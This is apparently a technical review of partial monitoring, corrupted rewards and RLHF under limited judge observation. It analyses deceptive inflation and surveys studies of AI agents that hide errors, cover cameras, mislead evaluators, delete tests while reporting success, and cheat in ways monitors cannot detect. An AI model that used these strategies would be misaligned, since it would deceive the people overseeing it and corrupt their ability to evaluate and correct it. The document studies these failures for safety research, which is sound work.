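Without the third action, the learner cannot succeed in this game, for the same reason as in Kosoy's example. Suppose a coin toss decides whether all the messages are spam or none are. On average, the learner mislabels half of them, while always taking the best single action would mislabel none.

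To find the best action, the learner needs to estimate differences in loss. For actions $a$ and $b$, it can do so if there is a function $w$ such that, for every outcome $x$,

$$L(a,x) - L(b,x) = \sum_{k} w\big(k, \Phi(k,x)\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\Phi(k,x)$ is the signal from action $k$. A game is globally observable if such a function exists for every pair of neighbouring actions. Two actions are neighbours if the sets of outcome probabilities for which they are optimal share a border. A game is locally observable if $w$ needs signals only from $a$ and $b$ themselves, or from actions whose loss is always the same weighted average of theirs.

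The spam filter is globally observable for every $c$, because "don't know" reveals the outcome and therefore the loss from each label. It is also locally observable when $c$ is between 0 and 0.5, because "don't know" is then the best answer whenever the probability of spam is between $c$ and $1-c$, which makes it each label's only neighbour. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) point out in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* that, with $c = 0.25$, a learner that divides its choices between the two labels can reduce its expected loss and gain information by answering "don't know" instead.

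If $c$ is above 0.5, "don't know" is never the best answer. The two labels are neighbours, and neither gives any information, so the learner has to choose an action that it knows to be inferior. The classification theorem shows how quickly regret must grow in the worst case, even for the best algorithm:

| Class | Condition | Growth of regret | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is optimal for all outcome probabilities | 0 | $c = 0$ |
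| Easy | Locally observable | $\sqrt{T}$ | $0 < c \le 0.5$ |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | $T^{2/3}$ | $c > 0.5$ |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | $T$ | No "don't know" action |

Ignoring constants, regret after a million rounds is about 1,000 in an easy game, 10,000 in a hard one and 1,000,000 in a hopeless one. A rough calculation explains the rate for hard games. If the learner asks $m$ times, it loses an amount proportional to $m$, and its estimate of the difference between the labels has an error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. Acting on that estimate can lose about $T/\sqrt{m}$ over the remaining rounds. The two losses balance when $m = T^{2/3}$, so regret is also about $T^{2/3}$.

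The classification took more than a decade to complete. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) named the four classes and covered most games with two outcomes. Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2018 paper extended the theorem to all finite games, but with an extra logarithmic factor in the rate for easy games. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removed that factor. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) describes classifying games with continuous actions as an open question.

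### Rewards behind a monitor

In a monitored Markov decision process, actions have lasting effects, including on whether the agent can see its rewards. The agent sees the state but receives information about its reward only through a monitor, such as a supervisor or a set of sensors. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. At each step the environment produces a reward $r^E$ and the monitor a reward $r^M$, often a penalty for using it. The agent should maximise

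$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(r^E_t + r^M_t\right)\right]$$

but the monitor either shows it the true $r^E$ or shows nothing. The environment reward counts in both cases. If a supervisor goes home, the agent's task stays the same.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, illustrate the difficulty with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the left end and can see a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent has to press it during training to find out which coin is worth more.

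Many exploration methods rely on optimism. The agent assumes that anything it has not tried is very good, tries it, and lowers its estimate if the reward is disappointing. In the corridor, an optimistic agent assigns the same high value to both coins. It goes to the left one because it is closer, does not see the reward, and so has no reason to lower its estimate or choose differently next time. It never presses the button, because pressing it incurs a penalty and, under its optimistic estimates, brings no benefit. Another common method draws a plausible model of the environment at random and follows the best policy for it. This also fails, because none of the models has a best policy that includes the button. As in a hard partial-monitoring game, the agent has to take an action it knows to be inferior.

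Parisi and colleagues therefore separate exploration from estimates of reward. Their agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state, including the monitor's states and actions. It heads for the state-action pair with the lowest count, $N$, if $\log t / N$ exceeds a threshold, where $t$ is the number of steps so far. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, it would aim to have tried every pair about 14 times after a million steps. It learns how to reach each pair by giving itself an artificial reward, which it can always see, for arriving there.

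They prove that the agent's behaviour converges to the optimal policy if it can reach every state from every other, the monitor never shows a false reward, and every environment reward is visible under some condition. In tests on small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor, theirs was the only method that learned the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every combination of world and monitor. Optimism did very well when all rewards were visible and actions had predictable effects, but it failed even with a monitor that hid each non-zero reward half the time.

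### Rewards that the agent can never see

Some rewards may be impossible to observe under any conditions, and an optimistic agent would keep trying to observe them forever. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* instead has the agent assume that any reward it has never seen is as low as possible. If one path leads to gold bars and another leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, and the agent can never see which, it should take the gold. The resulting policy is minimax-optimal, meaning that it has the best guaranteed value across all the reward functions that fit what the agent could ever observe.

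Pessimism could also stop the agent from looking for rewards that are merely hard to see. The algorithm therefore uses some episodes to observe rewards it has not yet seen, and the rest to maximise its cautious estimate. The upper bound on the number of steps it needs grows with $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the lowest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If a monitor shows rewards only one time in 20, the bound is about 20 times higher than if it always shows them. A matching result for a simpler problem indicates that no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

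The new algorithm outperformed Parisi and colleagues' method on 43 of 48 test problems and roughly matched it on the other five. In another test, where some rewards were permanently hidden, it learned to avoid the cells containing them, while the older method kept visiting them. Avoiding those cells was the right choice because the hidden rewards were all −10, the same as the pessimistic value the new algorithm used for them. The older method would also eventually learn to avoid them if it started from pessimistic estimates.

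Pessimism can do harm when the hidden rewards are good. Suppose the cleaning robot is also responsible for a room that no inspector visits. It has to assume that a clean floor there is worth 0, so cleaning seems to bring only the penalty of 0.2, and the robot never cleans the room.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) shows that a neural network can use observed rewards to guess hidden ones. In a simulation, a robot watered plants in a room where only the left half had a monitor. The network learned to predict rewards from those observed in the left half, and the robot used its predictions throughout the room. The robot watered the plants about equally well in both halves, although it had no way to test whether the plants on the right needed water.

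The same kind of guess went wrong when Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the right half, where watering them carried a hidden penalty. The robot watered them about as often as the other plants, even though they looked different. To make it more cautious, the researchers trained 500 networks on the visible rewards and chose a policy that did well even under the lowest estimates from random samples of ten networks. In a test with several new kinds of plant, the original robot watered one of them about four times per episode on average. The cautious robots watered it about a fifth as often and watered familiar plants slightly more. But a cautious robot would also neglect a new plant that needed water.

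What an agent learns also depends on how it treats missing rewards. In another of their tests, the robot could ask for monitoring at any step for a penalty of 0.2. A robot that counted every missing reward as 0 learned to ask at every step, because unmonitored watering seemed to earn nothing. A robot that ignored steps with missing rewards learned to ask whenever it watered a plant. Only the robot that filled in missing rewards with a learned estimate stopped asking and kept watering.

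### Rewards that may be false

Monitored processes usually assume that any reward the agent sees is true. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop this assumption. Their agent sees its state $s$, but instead of the true reward $R(s)$ it receives

$$R_{\text{obs}}(s) = C_s\big(R(s)\big)$$

where $C_s$ is an unknown function that may distort the reward differently in each state. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

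If every distortion of the reward is possible, the agent cannot learn the true reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every world then has a mirror world in which each true reward $R(s)$ is replaced by $1 - R(s)$ and the distortion is changed to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so if it averages 0.9 in one, it averages 0.1 in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The robot may suspect that the reward in the shower is false, but without further information, the false one could equally be the reward for baking a cake.

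Limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues consider worlds with at most two corrupt states and many good ones, where the agent can go anywhere and stay there. They study an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. After visiting every state, it settles in the one it considers best. But the same observations also fit a world in which that state has the lowest true reward and a different state has the highest. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent's worst-case regret is 0.99 per step. An agent that simply maximises the observed reward does equally badly. The first agent can still do well on average if its prior is accurate.

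### Cross-checking and random choice

Part of the difficulty is that the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If its sensor fails in the shower, its only evidence about the shower's reward comes from that faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues (2017) show how reports about a state's reward from other states help. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, all rewards are 0 or 1, and the agent receives 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. From these observations alone, the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1).

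Now suppose each state gives a report on both rewards, and both reports are (0, 1). At least one state is sound, and a sound state gives only true reports, so the true rewards must be (0, 1). If the reports disagreed, the agent could not tell which one to trust. In general, when up to $q$ states may be corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward if it can check each state either from a state known to be sound or from more than $2q$ states, because a majority of those must be right. Its average regret per step then falls to zero over time.

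Careful human evaluations in a laboratory could serve as the safe reports, and stories that describe many situations could provide the majority. Observing a person's actions may not be enough, because they mostly provide evidence about nearby states. The guarantee also requires that errors depend on the agent's location. If a supervisor wrongly believes that robots should stand in showers, the robot will receive the same mistaken feedback wherever it is.

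When no cross-checks are available, the agent can choose at random among many good options, which is called quantilisation. In the simplest version, it visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt and at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the states reach the threshold. With $\delta = 0.968$, the list has at least 32 states. The agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one and otherwise earns at least 0.968. Its regret is therefore at most about 0.06 per step, even if the corrupt state has the highest observed reward.

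Quantilisation offers less protection when there are few good options. If the cleaning robot chose at random between the two actions with the highest observed scores, it would clean half the time and cover the lens half the time. Its true value would be 0.625, compared with 0.45 for always covering the lens and 0.80 for always cleaning. Simply adding random actions to an ordinary policy may not help, because many different actions can lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues also define a version for environments where the agent cannot stay in one place, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

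*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes instead that true rewards change gradually between similar states while corrupt ones stand out. The designer supplies a measure of distance between states, and the true rewards of two states may differ by no more than the distance between them. The algorithm marks states that break this rule as corrupt, starting with the worst violations, until none remain. It then replaces the corrupt states' rewards with the lowest values consistent with the remaining states.

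In two small grid worlds, an agent trained on the corrupted reward earned an average true reward of 48. With the detection algorithm, it earned 64, the same as an agent trained on the true reward, but needed about twice as many episodes. The method needs a suitable distance measure and would miss a false reward that rises gradually enough to satisfy the rule.

### How much of a learned reward can observations reveal?

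Agents often plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts future observations and rewards from an internal state. The predicted reward may depend on parts of that state that observations never reveal. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, measure this with the reward observability fraction:

$$\text{ROF} = \frac{\lVert P g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

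The vector $g$ shows how the predicted reward responds to a small change in each number in the internal state. $P$ keeps only the part of $g$ that lies in the observable directions, those that observations over a fixed number of steps can reveal. For a linear approximation of the model with normally distributed noise, these observations provably carry information about every observable direction and none about directions perpendicular to them. The agent can still learn about the perpendicular directions indirectly if its prior belief links them to something observable.

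Suppose a model's internal state has two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, its predicted reward is $3z_1 + 4z_2$, and observations reveal only $z_1$. The fraction is the squared weight on $z_1$ divided by the sum of the squared weights, or 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36. If the model stored $4z_2$ instead of $z_2$, the weight on that number would fall from 4 to 1. The predictions would be the same, but the fraction would rise to 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. Smolyanskiy and Shock therefore warn against comparing the fraction across models.

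They tested the measure on a simulated lunar lander. In their model, new observations directly correct only 16 of the 272 numbers in the internal state. When they made the reward predictor use only those 16, the fraction rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in one pair of training runs and from 0.20 to 0.28 in another. The restriction did not reliably improve control. The lander's final score was lower with the restricted predictor in the first pair, and in the second, performance collapsed late in training with both predictors.

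Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the fraction could predict how well a planner using the model would perform, but the 2026 revision withdraws this. Across training runs, the correlation between the fraction and the planner's score ranged from −0.71 to +0.79. A warning rule based on the fraction caught two collapses in later runs and missed seven. None of 108 other statistics computed from the models and recorded data gave a reliable warning either, and prediction errors on recorded data often kept shrinking while the planner got worse. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend running the planner in the environment for a few test episodes, which works for the lander because the simulator reports the true score.

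## What is optimised when the judge sees less than the agent?

The lunar lander's simulator could report a true score, but no simulator can do this for a summary or a piece of advice, so designers ask people instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person looks at pairs of attempts at a task and picks the better one in each. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each attempt a number, and the agent then trains to earn high numbers. AI companies use variants of this method to train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

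The agent often sees more than its judge. For example, a chatbot that searches the web reads pages the user never opens, but the user still rates its answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The observed objective can therefore differ from the true one even if the agent sees the state perfectly.

### What a learner infers from the judge's choices

*When Your AIs Deceive You* gives a mathematical model of this situation. Let $\tau$ be the sequence of states in one attempt and $G(\tau)$ its return, the discounted sum of the true rewards. The usual model of a judge who sees everything is Boltzmann rationality, in which the judge prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ with probability

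$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[G(\tau) - G(\tau')]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The judge chooses at random between equally good attempts and picks the better one more reliably as the gap in return widens. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliable the judge is for a given gap. Because $\sigma$ can be inverted, a learner with enough comparisons can recover the differences in return from how often the judge prefers each attempt. For example, if $\beta = 1$ and the judge prefers one attempt to another 73% of the time, the preferred attempt's return is higher by about 1. These differences determine all the returns up to a shared constant, and adding a constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best.

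Now suppose the judge sees only a record $O(\tau)$ of the attempt, such as a log file or a video. The judge forms a belief $B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))$ about what really happened and compares the returns expected under that belief. A standard learner assumes that the judge saw everything. It inverts $\sigma$ as before and recovers, up to a constant,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau'), \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\big]$$

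Two attempts that leave the same record receive the same score, however different they were. Changing the order of the sums gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \sum_{\tau'} G(\tau') \sum_{\tau} P_\pi(\tau)\, B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))$$

where $P_\pi(\tau)$ is the probability of $\tau$ under the policy. The inner sum is the average probability that the judge assigns to $\tau'$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The true objective $J$ has the same form, with the real probability of $\tau'$ in its place. An agent can therefore raise $J_{\text{obs}}$ either by making good outcomes happen or by making the judge believe that they did.

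The derivation assumes unlimited comparisons and a record fully determined by the state. Random camera errors fit this assumption if the state includes whether the camera is about to err. The derivation also assumes that the judge's belief does not depend on the agent's policy. If the judge instead knew the policy and applied Bayes' rule to a correct model, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the agent on comparisons without a separate reward model, leads to the same $J_{\text{obs}}$.

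### The cleaning robot and its judge

The judge from the first section, who sees only the camera picture and assumes that the robot did nothing, fits this model. The robot's score is the judge's belief that the office is clean, 0.82 after "no mess" and 0.11 after "mess", minus the penalty for its action. Covering the lens therefore scores higher than cleaning, although cleaning is worth more. A more suspicious starting belief would not change this, because covering the lens scores higher whenever the judge gives "no mess" at least as much credit as "mess". The judge's mistake is to assume that the robot changed neither the office nor the camera.

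To describe such mistakes, *When Your AIs Deceive You* defines an overestimation error and an underestimation error for each attempt:

$$E^+(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)\big), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\big)$$

Only one of these can be positive for a given attempt, and $E^+ - E^-$ always equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over the attempts that a policy produces gives

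$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

| Action | True value $J$ | Judge's score $J_{\text{obs}}$ | Overestimation $\bar E^+$ | Underestimation $\bar E^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Clean | **0.80** | 0.55 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cover the camera | 0.45 | **0.77** | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The judge's two errors about the idle robot cancel out, so its rating is right on average. The judge never overrates a robot that cleans, but gives it at most 0.82 for an office that is certain to be clean.

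### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Two kinds of failure follow from these errors. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, which means the agent gains by looking better than it is. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error and a lower $J$, which means the judge misses less of the agent's good work but the agent does worse on the true objective.

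Overjustification makes poor use of time, though it can look like a virtue because the judge is better informed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives the analogy of a doctoral student who has an hour a week with a supervisor. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. Reporting for the whole hour would tell the supervisor more but leave no time for planning.

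"Deceptive" here describes a policy's effect on the judge's beliefs. It does not require intent, so a robot that learned to cover its lens by trial and error would qualify. Compared with cleaning, covering the lens meets both definitions, because it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 0.41 and lowers the underestimation error from 0.25 to 0.09 while reducing $J$. The word "overjustification" fits the robot badly, because covering the lens demonstrates nothing. The underestimation error falls partly because fewer offices are clean, so the judge has less good work to overlook.

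The paper's main theorem is that a policy optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$.

The proof starts from the fact that moving from the truly optimal policy to the one that the judge's score favours raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$. This increases $J_{\text{obs}} - J$, which equals $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$, so either $\bar E^+$ must rise or $\bar E^-$ must fall. If $\bar E^+$ rises, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because $J_{\text{obs}}$ has risen too. If $\bar E^-$ falls, the policy meets the definition of overjustification, because $J$ has fallen.

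The theorem does not show that training will go wrong in any particular task, or by how much. It also compares averages between two policies, so it does not imply that the judge overrates the agent that training produces. Suppose an agent chooses among four actions worth 10, −100, 5 and 3. The judge cannot tell the first two apart, or the last two, and considers the actions in each pair equally likely. It therefore gives each of the first two a score of −45 and each of the last two a score of 4. An agent trained on these scores avoids the best action, and if it takes the third, which is worth 5, the judge underrates it.

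An agent may also hide events that it did not cause. In another of the paper's examples, a task can begin in a good state or a bad one, and the judge cannot tell them apart. From the bad state, the agent can pass through the good state before the end, but this longer route reveals where it started. Suppose the bad state is worth −10 and the good one 1. The longer route has a return of −9, and the judge scores it correctly. Going straight to the end has a return of −10, but it looks the same as a task that began in the good state. A judge who considers both starts equally likely scores it at −4.5, so an agent that maximises the judge's score gives up a reward of 1 to hide the bad start.

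### Two software installations

The paper's two main examples involve an agent that installs software while the judge reads only the log. In the first, the agent installs drivers for a graphics chip, which earns 1. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its chips. Success earns another 10 and failure loses 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. If it hides a failure this way, it loses $5 + r$ instead, because the judge dislikes hidden errors. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge assigns probability $p_H$ to the agent having hidden a failure and $1 - p_H$ to it never having tried.

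Suppose installation succeeds with probability $p$ above 1/3, so that trying openly is the best policy. A visible failure lowers the agent's score by 5. A hidden one lowers it by only $p_H(5+r)$ on average, so an agent trained on the judge's choices hides errors whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the agent would stop hiding its errors only if the judge were more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If $p = 0.5$ and $p_H = 0.5$, trying openly has a true value and a score of 3.5. Hiding errors lowers the true value to 3.0 but raises the score to 4.5, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

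If $p$ is below 1/3, the agent should install the drivers and stop, but no level of suspicion from the judge makes it do so. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while a hidden attempt leaves one only when it fails and otherwise earns credit for a visible success. Hiding errors therefore always scores higher than stopping, as long as success is possible. A very suspicious judge makes the agent try openly, which is no better. With $p = 0.1$, $r = 1$ and $p_H = 0.9$, stopping is worth 1 but scores −4.4, while an open attempt is worth −2.5 and scores −2.5. This is overjustification, because the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail only to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

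In the second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success earns 5 and failure loses 1. By default, the log records only errors, so it shows nothing after a success. Verbose logging also records successes, but the entries are so long that the judge subtracts $r$ from the reward. If the log shows nothing, the judge believes with probability $p_D$ that the agent installed NumPy, and otherwise that it skipped the installation. The table shows the values for $p = 0.5$ and $r = 1$.

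| Action | True value | Score from a trusting judge ($p_D = 0.9$) | Score from a sceptical judge ($p_D = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | **4.50** | 0.50 |
| Install with default logging | **2.00** | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with verbose logging | 1.50 | 1.50 | **1.50** |

The agent switches from verbose logging to skipping the installation when

$$p_D > \frac{p(6-r)-1}{5}$$

which is 0.3 in this case. It never chooses default logging, the best policy, unless success is certain. Skipping NumPy always produces the silent log that default logging produces only when it succeeds, so it scores higher for any $p_D$. The judge can choose between an agent that does nothing and one that writes too much, but cannot get the right behaviour by adjusting how much to trust a silent log.

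The thresholds also held when a reward model learned from a simulated judge's choices. The researchers varied the judge's belief and the size of $r$, trained a reward model for each combination, and computed the best policy for it. In the CUDA example, behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. The NumPy example matched the formula in all but four settings, where the agent used verbose logging instead of skipping the installation as predicted. These tests confirm the calculation, but the simulated judge was programmed to follow the formula's assumptions.

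### Early evidence from people

In 2017, Amodei, Christiano and Ray reported an early case with human judges. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people compared videos of its attempts from a single camera angle. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The simulator's state included the positions of both objects, but the judges could not work out the depth from the videos.

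*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured a similar effect with 45 paid evaluators. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests.

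The researchers trained language models of about 7 billion parameters on rewards that imitated human judgment. For questions, they used two reward models, one learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments and one from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. They then compared evaluators' verdicts on the models before and after training.

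| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, average approval is $J_{\text{obs}}$ and average correctness is $J$. By the identity above, if approval rises and correctness doesn't, evaluators are approving more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones. Wen and colleagues found that they approved more wrong answers: on questions the model got wrong both before and after training on verdicts about similar arguments, evaluators approved 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. For programs, the corresponding share rose by 18.3 percentage points.

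The trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. The researchers tried to detect the misleading answers from the models' internal activity. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model with a deliberately planted flaw, but it did no better than chance on these models.

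### Agents that do more than anyone checks

Language models now carry out tasks with many steps, and their judges often see only the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that grading only the final state does not constrain the steps that led to it. For example, an agent that has to use a search tool may call it, ignore the results and guess the answer.

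Training can shift a model's cheating towards forms the judge cannot detect. In a controlled experiment, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trained small language models in six toy environments with a monitor that could detect only some forms of cheating. When training penalised or discarded the cheating the monitor detected, the models still cheated, but almost exclusively in ways it could not detect.

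Evidence from ordinary use is less direct. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes agents that stop early, claim to have finished and leave out what went wrong, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. The essay calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it mainly to how such tasks are graded in training. It reports that agents' write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers, and that runs in which agents cheated could look better while achieving less. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since followed with newer models. The essay gives a 70% chance that these problems will be much smaller within a year.

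*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) followed up on the essay by using a language model to judge how often agents oversold their work in about 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions in a public dataset and 0.1% of those from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. In one session, the agent failed to convert a test to a new format and deleted the test instead. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, but its summary for the user listed the tests as converted. A user who read only the summary was like the judge who reads a log without error messages. The study did not examine how the agents were trained, so it cannot show that a judge's limited view caused the behaviour.

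Seeing the agent's steps is sometimes enough to catch cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In one task, whose data contained no signal to learn, two AI judges agreed on 41 cases of cheating. In all of them the evidence lay in the sequence of steps, not in the visible code, and it was spread over a median of 52% of the interaction. A judge who looked only at the finished program would have missed these cases, and one who skimmed the record could easily have missed them too.

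In other tasks, the judge needs more than the agent's full sequence of steps. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task, the agent's steps and the outcome, and asked it to identify cheating. The model missed 65% of the real cases and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than chance. It lacked information from outside the agent's transcript, such as the grader's code, which shows which actions could affect the score, and records of whether those actions did affect it.

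Agents differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed average cheating rates of 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates count both fooling the scorer and crossing boundaries, as when an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, so they don't measure how often agents exploit a gap in what the judge sees. But they suggest that an opportunity to cheat does not determine what an agent will do.

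### Unrealistic judges and hurried judges

One objection to the theory is that it assumes people are Boltzmann-rational, and real people are not. They don't calculate expected returns, and in a complex environment they cannot hold beliefs about every possible sequence of states. *When Your AIs Deceive You* accepts both points but calls the assumption optimistic, because real judges also make mistakes that the model leaves out.

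Even without this assumption, the theorem applies to whatever score a reward model learns from biased or inconsistent choices, because its proof requires only that the agent maximises some score $G_{\text{obs}}$. The two errors then describe the faults of that score, which may no longer match what any judge believes.

Changing which record the judge prefers does not always solve the problem either. Suppose action A is worth 0, B is worth 1 and C is worth 2, but C turns into A one time in ten. C is the best choice, with an average value of 1.8. The judge sees one record for A and another for both B and C. If the judge prefers the record shared by B and C, the agent picks B, which always produces it. If the judge prefers A's record, the agent picks A. C is never the agent's only best choice, whatever the judge's preference between the two records.

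Real judges can do things that this model excludes, such as rerunning a program or asking the agent what it did. This is a stronger objection to the model's assumption of a fixed record than to its formula for choices.

Another objection is that some of the evidence concerns limited effort, not hidden state. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the whole passage or program but too little time to check it thoroughly. The formulas can cover this case by treating whatever the judge didn't read as unobserved, but the remedy is different. More time or better tools would have helped those evaluators, while studying the picture from a covered camera for longer reveals nothing about the floor. Most of the overselling in Zhang's study was also a matter of effort, since the judge found it by reading transcripts. The cheating in *BenchShield* could not be found that way because the transcript did not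 contain the necessary evidence.

Some failures may also come from a lack of skill. The small models in Wen and colleagues' experiments barely improved at their tasks, so persuasion may have been the easiest way to raise their scores. More capable agents might have less reason to mislead. In the CUDA example, an agent gains nothing by hiding errors if installation always succeeds. But skill does not always remove the incentive. The cleaning robot already cleans perfectly, yet even with no penalty for cleaning, it would score 0.75 by cleaning and 0.77 by covering the lens, because an uncovered camera sometimes shows a mess that isn't there.

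## Does the gap close when the judge allows for what it cannot see?

The judge's only mistake in scoring the covered lens 0.77 was to assume that the robot had done nothing. A better judge might know what the robot does, or work out what it is likely to do. The designer could also accept the judge's mistaken beliefs and correct for them when learning the reward. Knowing the robot's policy closes the gap completely, but a judge who knows it hardly needs to look at the results.

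### A judge who knows the policy

*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ if the judge knows the agent's exact policy and the environment, and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Let $B_\pi(\tau' \mid o)$ be the probability that such a judge gives to the course of events $\tau'$ after seeing the record $o$. Averaged over the records that the policy produces, this is the true probability of $\tau'$:

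$$\sum_{o} P_\pi(o)\, B_\pi(\tau' \mid o) = P_\pi(\tau')$$

The gap disappears when the judge allows for what it cannot see. The two objectives differed only because the judge's average probabilities differed from the true ones, and the allowance makes them match. The proof also covers noisy records.

For the cleaning robot, such a judge's average scores equal the true values: 0.50 for doing nothing, 0.80 for cleaning and 0.45 for covering the lens. The same is true of the history-based reward described earlier.

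*When Your AIs Deceive You* calls the assumption unrealistic, and points out that such a judge could give correct feedback without seeing anything, by calculating the policy's expected return. The policy also changes during training. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that a human can still form accurate beliefs if they know the agent's initial policy and the rule that updates it. For a large neural network, the human would have to predict its behaviour at every stage of training.

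Even this knowledge may not be enough, because training usually scores single attempts and not whole policies. Suppose the robot cleans half the time and covers the lens half the time, and the judge knows this but not which it did today. After "no mess", the judge believes the office is clean with probability 0.74. After "mess", the judge is certain that it is not clean. Attempts with cleaning then score 0.56 on average and attempts with covering 0.69. The overall average, 0.625, equals the true probability that the office is clean, but a training method that reinforces high-scoring attempts would still make the robot cover its lens more often.

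### A judge who anticipates the policy

Suppose the judge cannot see what the robot does, but knows the robot's options and expects it to maximise its score. The robot knows what the judge expects. In an equilibrium, the robot's action is its best response to the judge's expectation, and the expectation is correct.

| Judge expects the robot to | Credit for "no mess" | Credit for "mess" | Score for doing nothing | Score for cleaning | Score for covering |
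|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.55 | **0.77** |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | **1.00** | 0.80 | 0.95 |
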